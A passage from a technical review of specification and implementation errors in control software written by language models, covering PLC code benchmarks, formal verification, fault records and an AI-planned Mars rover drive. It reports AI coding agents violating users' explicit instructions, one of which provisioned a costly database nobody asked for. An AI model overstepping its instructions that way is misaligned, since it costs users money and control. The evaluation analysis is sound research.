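
| Fault | HSE: primary cause | Lutz: program fault | Prokop: origin, and whether code was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The float jams at 1.50 m | Specification, or maintenance | Missing operation (no check on the reading) | Sensor input; missing |
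| The programmer types 2.80 for 1.80 | Design and implementation | Wrong limit | Code; not missing |
| The engineer takes 90 per cent of the volume as 90 per cent of the height | Specification | Wrong limit | Code; not missing |

Only the last row is a pure misreading, and only HSE's scheme separates it from the typing error at this level. Lutz's second question would separate them too, but the answer depends on what the developers remember or wrote down. Even within one scheme, investigators can classify the jammed float differently, blaming the specification if they think floats inevitably jam, or maintenance if they think a technician should have cleaned it.

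Real incidents are also hard to classify. Prokop counts the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as a programming error, because a number overflowed in an unprotected conversion. But engineers had left the conversion unprotected on purpose, because the value could never grow that large on the earlier Ariane 4. Someone who starts from that decision would blame a false assumption about the environment. Prokop's team also put the Boeing 737 MAX among nine "unknown-unknowns", situations the project could not reasonably have known about, even though Boeing had its test pilot's ten-second simulator result years before the crashes.

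Accident reports sometimes lack the information needed to classify a software fault. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studied the role of software in spacecraft accidents, found that several official reports implicated the software without investigating its development.

It would be a mistake to use any of these percentages as a base rate for AI-written software. But they all indicate that a substantial minority of serious faults in human-written control systems began with what people asked for or assumed. Lutz's comparison also suggests that this share grows as the consequences get worse.

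### Records of faulty AI-written code

The largest of the recent studies, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), is superficially similar to Lutz's count, but covers AI models. It analysed 86,726 faulty programs that seven language models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed or raised an error while running. The most common compilation faults were trivial, such as a missing library import, and the most common run-time fault was reading past the end of a list.

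Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer, because someone has to work out what a program was meant to do before calling its output wrong. A compiler error or a crash produces a message that identifies the fault, but a specification error almost never does. The tank program with the jammed float compiles and runs for months without a crash, so it would never have entered the collection.

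Including the wrong answers would not have helped much. The programs solved 1,651 programming-contest problems, each with a complete written description and a set of tests. The problems involve no physical plant with parts that can fail, such as a float that jams. The description is by definition the requirement, so a wrong answer can only be an implementation error.

The results show how much a fault record depends on what detects the faults. Numeric overflow made up 44 per cent of the run-time errors in Rust but about 4 to 5 per cent in the other languages. A Rust program running in debugging mode checks for overflow and stops when it occurs. In C, C++ and Java the program usually continues with a wrong number, and the fault either causes another failure later or does not appear in the count.

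Sending the error message back to the model has a similar effect. When Nogueira and colleagues did this for a missing import, the import error disappeared in about 80 per cent of cases, but only 12 per cent of the programs then passed all their tests. With run-time errors, 20 to 34 per cent of the programs, depending on the type of error, ended up running normally but giving wrong output, a less visible fault. Most of the models were small or at least a generation old, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

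Studies of real projects use other detectors. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) covers changes that five AI coding assistants made in more than 6,000 public code repositories. Its researchers checked the code before and after each change with static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program. These tools can flag an unused variable or an unsafe memory operation, but they have no information about what the software's owners wanted.

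*Between the Commits* (2026) examines errors corrected before a change enters a project's history, using transcripts of sessions in which Claude, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a whole codebase. In 15 of 105 cases where Claude generated code, a test failed and Claude later corrected the error. Eight of those errors were in the tests themselves, four were in the code, and in the other three Claude had not updated a test after a correct change. Studies that rely on the project's history miss all 15. A test states part of what a program should do, so more of these mistakes were in the statements of intended behavior than in the code. Claude found them only because test and code disagreed, and if it had based both on the same misreading, the test would have passed and the error would have gone unnoticed.

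Complaints from users are better suited to finding specification errors, because users compare what happened with what they wanted. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues that users had filed about AI coding tools, and 326 of the failures were high or critical in severity. Many were violations of explicit instructions rather than specification errors, but others come closer. One developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset, apparently without saying that it needed to be cheap, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month. The developer found out six months later, from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

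Even a complaint requires someone to notice the problem, trace it to the tool and bother to report it. An error that raises a cloud bill can show up within a month, whereas a wrong assumption about a float may stay harmless for years.

### AI-written commands on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m along the rim of Jezero Crater, on routes that Claude had planned. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover directly. Human planners normally study the terrain and send a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, and the rover's own navigation system steers around obstacles between them. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

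According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude used high-resolution orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid a continuous path between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a special-purpose language for Mars rovers. It built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft.

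The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover with more than 500,000 variables. JPL describes the simulation as a way to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, which is a form of verification. Anthropic describes it as a check on where the rover would end up and what hazards it would meet, which is closer to validation, to the extent that the simulated terrain is accurate.

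The engineers then reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Anthropic gives one example, which it attributes to photographs taken from the ground, not to the simulation. The photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there into finer steps than Claude had chosen. In the terms of the Zave–Jackson formula, the plan depended on the assumption that the view from orbit showed the ground well enough, and the drivers checked that assumption against evidence that had not been used to make the plan. Nobody drove the original version, so it is unknown whether it would have caused trouble.

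The drives show that a language model can write commands that take a rover safely across Mars when experts supply the context and review the result. They are weak evidence of reliability, because a planner whose routes failed three times in ten would still complete two in a row about half the time. Both accounts also come from organisations that took part in the drives and had an interest in their success.

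### How widely developers use AI-written code in equipment

Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports a survey of people who work on embedded software, which runs inside equipment such as vehicles, medical devices and industrial plant. Of the respondents, 83 per cent said they had deployed AI-generated code in production systems, and 93 per cent expected to use more within two years.

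RunSafe Security, which ran the survey, sells protection for embedded software, so it had a commercial interest in showing that AI-generated code is both common and risky. Help Net Security does not give the number of respondents. The 83 per cent includes people who had deployed such code only "in limited cases", and embedded software includes displays and data logging as well as control logic. The figure supports the claim that AI-written code is running inside physical equipment, but not that AI models write 83 per cent of the code in that equipment, or that they write the parts that move valves and brakes.

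Ninety-six per cent of respondents were confident that their existing tools could find vulnerabilities in AI-generated code. Such tools can search for known kinds of vulnerability, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. No scanner would flag a shut-off level based on height instead of volume, because it is not a vulnerability.

### What a lack of reported accidents would mean

A third of the surveyed organisations had suffered a cyber incident involving embedded software in the previous year, but they did not attribute these incidents directly to AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues incidents involving AI agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools, and covers physically embodied autonomous systems as well as software agents. It merges 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court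 records and the press, into 487 records dating from 2022 to September 2026. In 184 of them, somebody suffered real harm.

An accident caused by AI-written control code would fit awkwardly into these records. In 380 of them, an AI agent itself took the action. When a model writes a PLC program and an engineer installs it, the model is no longer running by the time a tank overflows. The closest category, with 36 records, covers cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. An accident could be included there only if a public source identified the AI system as the code's author. Plant investigators have little reason to record that, and Leveson's experience suggests that some would not look into how the software was developed at all.

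Kumar and colleagues warn against inferring rates from the catalogue, since it has no count of the agents in use. Its contents also depend heavily on who publishes. A generative AI system acted in 336 of the records, and 24 per cent of these involved real harm. One website supplied 75 of the 336, and excluding the ten largest sources raises the share involving real harm to 40 per cent.

These records leave open whether AI-written control software has already caused a physical accident. If a thorough search of the news and the incident databases found no such accident, the significance of that result would depend on how many accidents are publicly reported with the code's author identified. In an invented example, 10,000 machines run AI-written control code for a year, and a specification error causes a serious accident in one machine in a thousand, which makes ten accidents. If one accident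 in fifty leads to a public report that names an AI model as the author, the chance of seeing no such report is about 82 per cent. If the errors were twenty times as common, there would be 200 accidents, and that chance would fall to about 2 per cent. Finding no reports would therefore be good evidence against a very high accident rate but almost none against a moderate one. If investigators always established and published who or what had written the code and its specification, even ten accidents would be hard to miss.

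## Experiments on industrial control programs written by language models

Fault records leave out failures that nobody noticed or reported. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right behaviour and can count every departure from it. Several groups have run such experiments on PLC programs written by language models. Most of the failures they found are ordinary bugs, measured against complete specifications. But in October 2026 one experiment produced a program that satisfied its formal specification but left the machine standing still.

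### From prose to a running program

A plant's control program usually begins as a control narrative, a prose document that describes how each part of the plant should behave. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes narratives of five to more than 500 pages, which contractors write without a particular vendor's controller in mind. The prose may be inexact, inconsistent or incomplete. The narrative comes with an I/O list, a table of the signals between the controller and the plant. A control engineer reads both and writes the program, often in Structured Text, a programming language that resembles Pascal.

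A language model can do this translation. It receives the prose, the signal list and often library code that a search tool has found, and it returns a program. The easiest check is to compile the program, which catches bad syntax, unknown names and mismatched types. The first result that developers of these systems report is often the share of programs that compile. *AutoPLC Generating Vendor Aware Structured Text for Programmable Logic Controllers* reports more than 90 per cent on 914 tasks, at an average cost of 13 cents each. But a compiler would accept the tank program whether its limit was 1.80 or 2.80.

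Some systems add a formal verifier. In *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), several language-model agents plan the program, write it, fix compiler errors and check it against formal properties, such as "whenever the alarm is on, the valve is shut". Language models write both the properties and the code from the same prose description. Other systems run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with expected ones, which a model may also have written. When a check fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which revises the code.

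### Errors that disappear before the last scan

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, measured how many errors a compiler misses, using a benchmark of 301 tasks called CycleBench. They started from existing Structured Text programs, wrote a description of each with a language model's help, and had two PLC engineers check the descriptions against the programs. The model under test is given the description and the list of signals but not the original program. An evaluator then runs the new program and the original on the same inputs and compares every output after every scan, for a total of 61,424 scans.

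Eight models attempted each task in four ways, once from a single direct prompt and once through a version of each of three published systems, including AutoPLC and Agents4PLC. Of the 9,632 attempts, 83.99 per cent compiled and 72.07 per cent matched the original throughout, so about one in seven compiled programs failed to match it when run. With direct prompting, 84.93 per cent compiled and 74.63 per cent matched. From direct prompts, the models matched 87 per cent of originals of up to 20 lines, but only 49 per cent of those longer than 80 lines.

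A shift register shows how such a failure can stay hidden. It has four output bits, Q0 to Q3. On each shift, a new bit D0 enters Q0 and every old bit moves one place along. A set command turns all four bits on, and a reset turns them all off. Structured Text carries out assignments in order, so the original program starts from the far end:

```
Q3 := Q2;  Q2 := Q1;  Q1 := Q0;  Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the assignments forwards:

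```
Q0 := D0;  Q1 := Q0;  Q2 := Q1;  Q3 := Q2;
```

Now Q1 receives the value that has just entered Q0 and passes it to Q2, and each later bit does the same, so the new bit fills the whole register in one scan.

| Scan | Command | Correct Q0–Q3 | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

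The program compiles, runs to the end and finishes with the right outputs, so a test that checked only the final outputs would pass it. But if the bits recorded which of four stations on a conveyor held a box, the program would have lost track of three boxes at scan 12.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens in 157 programs that five of the models wrote from a direct prompt, all of which compiled and ran but were wrong. Checking only the final scan of each test missed 98 of them, checking every fifth scan missed 34, and checking every second scan missed 11. Some of these errors would matter more than others on a real machine. In another example, a program called a timer before updating the timer's input, so a light came on one scan late. The evaluator counts a late light and three lost boxes as one failure each, so the 72.07 per cent is not the share of programs that would be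 safe to use.

A reviewer attributed 154 of the 157 failures to implementation errors and the other three to rounding differences. The largest groups were outputs updated wrongly (43), faulty arithmetic or limits (35), and timers or other blocks called in the wrong order (25). A second annotator independently classified 40 of the cases and chose the same category for 33. As with the programming contests in the previous section, specification errors could hardly have appeared in this list, because the expected outputs came from running the original program and the engineers had already corrected or removed descriptions that disagreed with it.

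The same experiments also contain another kind of specification error, in tests that the models wrote. In Chen and colleagues' CycleGen system, a model writes test cases first and then, in a separate session, five candidate programs. The system repairs compilation errors and keeps the candidate that does best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63 to 83.31 per cent, but choosing by the tests contributed only 1.62 percentage points. The rest came from having more candidates and repairing them.

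A pilot on 24 tasks suggests why the tests helped so little. The researchers ran the models' test suites on the original programs, which are correct by definition. Of the 138 suites that ran repeatably, only 75 accepted the original program in full. The rest rejected it because the model had predicted the wrong outputs. A test suite is a specification, and these differed from the requirement. Writing the code and tests in separate sessions stops the model from fitting the tests to its code, but Chen and colleagues point out that the same misunderstanding of the prose can still affect both.

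### Adding a simulated plant

CycleBench feeds the program a fixed series of inputs. There is no closed loop, because the program's outputs never affect later readings, so the benchmark would not reveal that a program was waiting for a signal its own actions should cause. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects the program to a simulated plant. After each scan, the simulator moves the devices as the program commands and calculates what the sensors would read at the next scan.

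PLCWorld has 100 tasks, about half on moving equipment into position and half on handling workpieces. Kim and colleagues based them on control patterns from 2,201 industrial project files and engineering documents, but invented the layouts and numbers. Each task comes with several permitted conditions, such as slower or faster devices, which makes 473 cases in total. Four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions, and the researchers revised 18 of them. To check the evaluator, the researchers ran a reference program for each task, which succeeded in every case, and 542 deliberately faulty programs, each of which triggered the rule it was meant to break.

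In one typical failure, the program commands a gripper to close on a workpiece, waits for a fixed time and then commands a lift to raise the workpiece. In one of the easy tasks, the gripper may take from 0.10 to 0.20 seconds to close and hold. A program that waits 0.15 seconds works with a gripper that takes 0.12 seconds, but with one that takes 0.18, the lift rises and leaves the workpiece behind, even though the commands are in the right order. A better program would wait for the sensor signal showing that the gripper is holding something.

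In PLCWorld, a program that commands the gripper to close, waits 0.15 seconds and then lifts contains an implementation error. The task description gives the range of closing times, and every model's instructions include a warning that a command does not prove the physical action has finished. If an engineer had specified "close the gripper, wait 0.15 seconds, then lift", the same program would follow its specification, and the mistake would be the engineer's assumption about how quickly the gripper closes.

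GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, wrote each program from a single prompt. Its success rate depended strongly on the type of task:

| Difficulty | What depends on what | Cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Steps within one basic function | 83.96% |
| Medium | Several functions of one job | 84.09% |
| Hard | Separate jobs that share equipment or space | 24.51% |

Kim and colleagues caution that the groups differ in other ways too. The easy positioning tasks average about nine signals, and the hard ones average 128. The drop may therefore reflect task size as well as the need to coordinate several jobs.

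Each program had to parse, use only supported language features and declare the right signals before it was simulated. The programs that passed this check accounted for 1,393 of GPT-5.5's 1,419 cases (three attempts at each of 473). In 520 of these 1,393 cases (37.33 per cent), the program failed the task, broke a safety rule or did both. It failed without breaking a rule in 289 cases, did both in 215, and completed the task while breaking a rule in 16, for instance by moving a device when an interlock forbade it. Checking only whether the task was completed would count those 16 as successes.

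This first check is weaker than a compiler, but a compiler does not seem to be enough either. Even when a real compiler had accepted the program, 44 per cent of cases failed for one of the published systems that Kim and colleagues adapted, and 40 per cent failed for their version of AutoPLC. The programs were not merely slow. Across all the models and systems, 2,429 failures included a missed deadline, and only 45 of these became successes when the researchers doubled the time allowed for the task.

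The direct tests understate what an engineer could get from the same model, because it had one attempt, no tools and no feedback. However, letting systems revise their code did not clearly help. Kim and colleagues adapted four published systems that could do this and ran them all on GPT-5.5. The systems completed between 53 and 63 per cent of all cases, compared with 61 per cent for a matched set of direct attempts. They got feedback from compilers, verifiers and their own tests, but not from the simulated plant.

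The plants in PLCWorld are simplified. The simulator does not model contact forces, so a gripper cannot drop a part by holding it too loosely. Nobody has compared the simulated responses with measurements from real equipment. Newer language models may also do better.

### The circular wait

One program Kim and colleagues examined came from their version of Agents4PLC, again with GPT-5.5. They had to reconstruct the system from its description because the published code was incomplete. The program has the seemingly trivial task of releasing a workpiece that a gripper already holds above a ready receiver. A sensor signal, X22, turns on when the receiver has received the workpiece.

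The model read X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready, and it did so twice. It wrote a program that opens the gripper only when X22 is on, and it wrote formal properties that require the same. With "received" standing for X22, the essential logic comes to four lines:

```
Program:     open := start AND received
Property 3:  if start and received, then open
Property 4:  if open and not yet finished, then received
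Plant:       received turns on only after open
```

The program satisfies property 3 because it opens the gripper when "start" and "received" are on, and property 4 because it never opens the gripper without "received". The verifier confirmed both properties for every sequence of inputs, and the proof was valid.

In the simulated plant, "received" is off at first, so the gripper stays closed and the workpiece stays where it is. "Received" is therefore still off at the next scan, and at every later scan for the same reason. Kim and colleagues ran the program for 1,600 scans under each of the task's three conditions, and the gripper never opened. The program broke no safety rule, since a gripper that never moves cannot drop or hit anything.

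The verifier could not find the deadlock because the verification problem did not include the fourth line. It had no model of the plant and let every sensor take any value at any time. Many of the sequences it examined had "received" on from the start, which the real receiver could never produce. Property 3 is vacuous in the plant, but a vacuity check on the verifier's model would not detect this, because "received" does turn on in that model.

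A different property would have exposed the fault even without a plant model. If the specification had required the gripper to open at some point after the start signal, the verifier could have found a sequence in which "received" stays off forever and the program fails. But a writer who takes X22 as permission to release has no reason to require that the gripper open without it. Adding a plant model would not be enough if the same person wrote it, since a simulated receiver that turned X22 on as soon as it was ready would let the wrong program finish its job.

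The program and the properties shared the mistake even though they were generated in separate sessions. The system derived the properties from the task description without access to the program or its plan, so it cannot have copied the misreading from the code. The same model misread the same line about the same signal both times. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, by contrast, models were shown a faulty program and fitted the contract to it.

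The task description explained X22 correctly, so the program contains an implementation error relative to that description. The mistake counts as a specification error because the verifier's properties also contained it, as with the tank limit that a model mistranslates into logic.

Kim and colleagues present this as one example and do not estimate how common it is. Their counts allow a little more to be worked out:

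| Result of the property check | Programs | Cases completed in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| All properties proved | 11 | 37 of 40 |
| At least one property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 |
| A property held vacuously | 6 | 16 of 26 |
| Verifier ran out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 |

The circular-wait program failed in all three of its cases, so it must account for all three failures in the first row. The other ten programs worked every time. Eleven programs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but every failure the proofs let through came from a misread specification rather than a bug in the code.

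More surprisingly, the programs in the second row, which failed the property check, succeeded in the plant about as often as those that passed it (92 per cent in both rows). Some of the violated properties may have been wrong, or violated only by sensor sequences that the plant never produces. The table cannot show which, because the groups contain different tasks. It does show that the results of checking these machine-written properties were a poor guide to whether the machine would work. In most tasks the verifier did not finish, so there was no result.

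### Running the program against its own tests

The system with the most thorough checks is *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), built at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. Its agent writes the code, reviews it against a checklist, compiles it with the existing project and loads it into a running controller. The agent then forces sensor inputs to chosen values and observes the outputs. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, so the system cannot approve a program based on tests that an older version passed.

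In a refinery example, running the program revealed an error that compiling it had not. The program must set a flow controller to 500 when the flow is too low and to 2,500 when the flow sensor has failed, and the sensor fault takes priority if both happen. Agents4PLC's version compiled, but its last assignment gave low flow priority. SemaPLC's first version also compiled, but it used a single value for both situations. When SemaPLC's agent ran the program and forced a low flow, the output was 2,500 instead of 500, and the agent corrected the code. Both mistakes were implementation errors, since the requirement was clear.

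Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC with seven models. On 117 small programs, its average pass rate was 72.6 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent for the best competing system. A program passed if the verifier proved at least 80 per cent of the task's properties, so it could violate one in five and still pass. On 65 larger tasks, each part of an existing project, SemaPLC scored 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program, against 31.4 for the next best system. Programs that did not build scored zero. In a test with one model, adding the checks one at a time raised this score from 23.1 to 54.1, and the last 10 points came from running the code.

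The 117 small tasks came from the Agents4PLC benchmark, and Tu and colleagues had PLC engineers audit the properties before using them. They revised 53 tasks and found wrong constants, contradictory properties, thresholds with no basis in the requirement, and tautologies, which every program satisfies. Some revisions only clarified a vague requirement, but a large share of the tasks in this established benchmark contained specification errors, which also affect the scores other groups obtained on the unrevised version.

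In a separate collection of SemaPLC programs, the verifier also could not prove or disprove any of the 174 properties for the 32 programs that contained a common type of timer. Many machine faults, such as the gripper's fixed wait, depend on timers. Tu and colleagues suggest running the program to check such properties.

Running the program can also miss errors, as the circular wait shows. An agent that takes X22 as a sign of readiness would force X22 on, see the gripper open and record a pass. Forcing a sensor replaces the plant's actual response with the one the tester expects. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that code and generated tests can share a mistaken interpretation, so they scored SemaPLC with separate tests that the agent could not see.

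Two other groups ran SemaPLC on their own benchmarks, with different results. In CycleBench, using GPT-4o, SemaPLC's checks accepted 75 programs, and 69 of them matched the original on every scan. In PLCWorld, using GPT-5.5, the checks accepted the programs for 89 tasks, but these completed only 242 of 414 cases in the simulated plant, or 58 per cent. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and adaptations differ, but the difference is in the expected direction. CycleBench tests whether outputs are right for given inputs, which is nearly what forced-input tests check, while PLCWorld tests whether the program completes the job.

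KUKA already uses the system in its engineering software. Tu and colleagues cite internal project reports that it cut development time by an average of 45 per cent, and quote an engineer whose team took one day to finish a job expected to need overtime. Neither the reports nor the quotation covers errors found later on site.

### Control narratives and physical plants

ABB, one of the largest makers of industrial control systems, took a different approach with Spec2Control, which Koziolek and colleagues designed. The model chooses function blocks, connects them and sets their parameters rather than writing free-form code. Function blocks are ready-made, tested pieces of control logic, such as a valve driver or a flow controller. This rules out many of the bugs in CycleBench, since the model never writes the code inside a block.

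Koziolek and colleagues studied dozens of ABB customers' narratives but could not publish them, so they generated ten synthetic ones. They modelled these on large plants such as a refinery, a steelworks and a desalination plant's intake, and control engineers checked that they were realistic. The narratives have 65 sections, and experts reviewed a correct diagram for each. With GPT-5, Spec2Control picked the right control strategy in all 65. It made 98.6 per cent of the required connections and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. In the other five it omitted a value or invented one.

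These figures cover only the main wiring. They exclude glue logic, the timers, arithmetic and yes-or-no conditions that join the blocks, because there are many valid ways to write it. Nobody ran the diagrams against simulated sensors and actuators. Koziolek and colleagues rely on the tested blocks and on the simulation and acceptance tests that any plant goes through before it starts.

Spec2Control saves an estimated 94 to 96 per cent of the labour, based on five minutes of corrections compared with the 86 to 128 minutes an engineer would need to draw a diagram by hand. This leaves out checking that the diagram means the right thing, estimated at a median of 43 minutes either way. Including the checking on both sides reduces the saving to about 63 to 72 per cent, and checking would then take up about 43 of the remaining 48 minutes.

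Comparing a diagram with a narrative cannot reveal a mistake in the narrative itself. In one sample passage, acid may flow into a chemical reactor only while the level is above 20 per cent and below 90 per cent. The upper limit prevents an overflow. Taken alone, the lower limit means that the controller will not let acid into an empty reactor until the reactor is a fifth full. Presumably a separate start-up procedure fills it first, but the passage does not mention one, and Spec2Control does not yet handle start-up sequences. Without such a procedure, a controller built from a diagram that followed the narrative exactly could wait forever.

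Koziolek and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes added blocks the narrative had not mentioned, and that a control engineer would have added the same ones. In other cases the test library had no suitable block for a safety feature such as a permitted range, and the model either devised its own logic or left the feature out. Each addition or omission is a decision about what the plant should do, and a reviewer who checks only what the narrative mentions may miss it.

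The SemaPLC tests used the same 65 sections, rewritten as Structured Text projects, as their larger tasks. The best score for any system with any model was 65.4 out of 100. The tests did not include Spec2Control, and matching outputs exactly is much harder than wiring connections correctly. Still, the two sets of results suggest that getting 98.6 per cent of connections right is not a reliable forecast of how often the plant would behave correctly.

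Koziolek and colleagues also tried Spec2Control on parts of real projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works. They report the same quality for self-contained sections without step-by-step sequences, but give no counts. They had to interview experienced engineers about how to combine the blocks in each ABB library before Spec2Control could use it properly.

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, found a similar need on a physical machine at Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, a German research institute. The machine pushes metal discs of three colours onto a conveyor belt, adds inserts to some of them and sorts the discs into boxes. Their assistant had the full list of signals with descriptions, the labels and some existing programs, but not the layout or the meaning of the signals. The engineers therefore had to explain where the disc magazines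 were, which sensor value meant that a magazine was loaded, which way the belt ran and in what order the discs passed the actuators.

With that explanation, the assistant wrote code that compiled and ran a new sorting sequence on the machine. Kersting and Benndorf report that, in their setting, AI agents often write correct code only when they know the real layout. They have not yet measured how much difference the explanation makes, and the evidence comes from a single small plant. The facts they had to supply are environment assumptions, the $D$ in the Zave–Jackson formula. The misread signal in the circular wait was the same kind of fact.

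## Experiments on specifications written by language models

In the circular-wait program, a model misread one signal and repeated the mistake in the formal properties, so the proof succeeded. To measure how often this happens, researchers need requirements whose meaning they can determine without the model. Most have used programming-contest problems, which come with precise descriptions and many tests. A few have used real requirements for aircraft and satellites.

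### Contracts for faulty programs

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* covers the case where nobody yet knows whether the program is correct. The researchers collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 were wrong. Each model received the problem description and one program, with no hint that the program might be faulty, and wrote a contract. A contract consists of a precondition, a postcondition and whatever else the proof requires, such as loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop). The verifier then tried to prove that the program meets the contract. If the program is wrong, a faithful contract should make the proof fail.

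The proof can also fail because the contract is wrong, and it can succeed for two bad reasons. Suppose a program should return the higher of two level readings, $a$ and $b$, and a faulty version always returns $a$. Four contracts for it illustrate the labels:

| Label | The contract requires that | Proof for the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the result is one of the readings and at least as high as both | fails |
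| Wrong | the result is the lower reading | fails |
| Weak | the result is one of the readings | succeeds |
| Misled | the result is $a$ | succeeds |

The weak contract holds for both the correct program and the faulty one, so it does not rule out the fault. The misled contract describes the fault as the requirement.

Three models wrote contracts for all 903 faulty programs:

| Contract | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
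|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid (syntax or type errors) | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Each model wrote a contract that was both valid and faithful for about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid contracts than the other models but hardly more that were faithful. Of its 33 contracts that wrongly passed, 27 repeated the program's error.

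These labels are rough. The researchers sorted the 1,730 valid contracts automatically by converting each into checks and running the faulty program with those checks on up to 40 of the contest's tests. A contract counts as correct if the proof fails and the checks stop more than 40 per cent of the runs that give a wrong answer, so a contract that misses half of those runs can still qualify. But GPT-5.5 tends to write elaborate contracts that these checks cannot handle, and some of its 303 unclassified contracts may be faithful. The true share for GPT-5.5 could therefore be well above or somewhat below a quarter.

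The rule for separating weak from misled contracts is odder. A contract that passes counts as misled if its checks stop a fair number of runs, and as weak if they stop almost none. But the contract "the result is $a$" would count as weak even though it copies the program's fault, because the faulty program always returns $a$ and the check would stop no runs. Human readers who reviewed 50 of GPT-5.5's contracts labelled 19 misled and 6 weak, close to the automatic proportions. So copying is probably the more common fault for this model, though the exact figure of 27 deserves little weight.

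### Why contracts copy the code

A contract that a model derives from a program inherits the program's mistakes, so the proof shows only that the program behaves as written. If a programmer types 2.80 instead of 1.80 in the tank program, a contract derived from the code will require an open valve at every reading below 2.80 m. The verifier will prove that the program meets this contract, and the tank will overflow.

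Copied contracts are also the easiest to prove. The same researchers had the models write contracts for the 500 correct programs from three different sets of inputs. Across the three models, the verifier proved 22.7 per cent of contracts written from the code alone, 18.5 per cent of those written from the code and the description, and 9.3 per cent of those written from the description and the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type). One program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure of order $n$ and returns $2n(n-1)+1$. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a contract with the same formula, which the verifier proved immediately. When it also had the description, it followed the description and defined the figure step by step, with $4(n-1)$ new cells at each step. The verifier could not complete the induction needed to show that this definition agrees with the formula. The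 second contract was more informative, because the first would have passed just as easily if the formula had been wrong in both the code and the contract.

Measuring a specification writer by how often the proof succeeds therefore partly rewards copying from the code. The proof does need the code, because a loop invariant has to refer to the program's own variables. It would be safest to take the postcondition from the description and the invariants from the code, but somebody would still have to check that the postcondition stays unchanged. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, asked models to complete the specifications of 303 C functions whose intended behaviour the input already stated, in prose or in logic. The models changed the meaning of the pre- and postconditions in about 8 per cent of cases, and changed what the source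 code did in 9 per cent. Only 31.4 per cent of the functions passed verification, mostly because the models made mistakes specific to VeriFast.

Wrong passes are a minority of all outcomes, but they make up a larger share of the passes. When GPT-5.5 was given both the description and the code, its contracts let through 25 per cent of the correct programs and 3.7 per cent of the faulty ones. If there were equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, about 13 per cent of those that passed would be faulty. For GPT-5.4-mini the figure would be about 39 per cent.

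Faulty programs passed verification more often when they had no loops, because the verifier seldom proves anything about a loop. Of the 193 faulty programs without loops, 63 passed against GPT-5.4-mini's contracts, compared with only 20 of the 710 with loops. For GPT-5.5 the counts were 18 and 15. Much PLC code has no loops, because the controller repeats the program on every scan, so the rates for programs without loops are probably more relevant to control software.

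### Repair guided by the verifier

The researchers also built RULER, a two-stage system. In the first stage, the model infers the pre- and postconditions from the description alone. In the second, it also receives the program, writes the contract, and revises it using the verifier's messages. A model acting as judge decides when to stop, and may stop while the proof is still failing, because the proof should fail if the program is faulty.

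Separating the stages made almost no difference on its own. Across all three models, the number of faithful contracts for faulty programs rose from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. This suggests that seeing the code is only part of the problem, which fits the earlier counts, where GPT-5.5 wrote 156 wrong contracts and 27 misled ones.

Adding the repair rounds raised the number to 799, or 29.5 per cent. For correct programs, the share that passed rose from 18.5 to 24.3 per cent. But GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three, did slightly worse on faulty programs with repair than without it (251 faithful contracts against 256). Its share of faithful contracts peaked after the first round and then fell. When a proof fails on a correct program, the contract or its invariants need work, but when the program is faulty, the contract may already be right and further revision can only make it worse. The model has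 no reliable way to distinguish the two cases.

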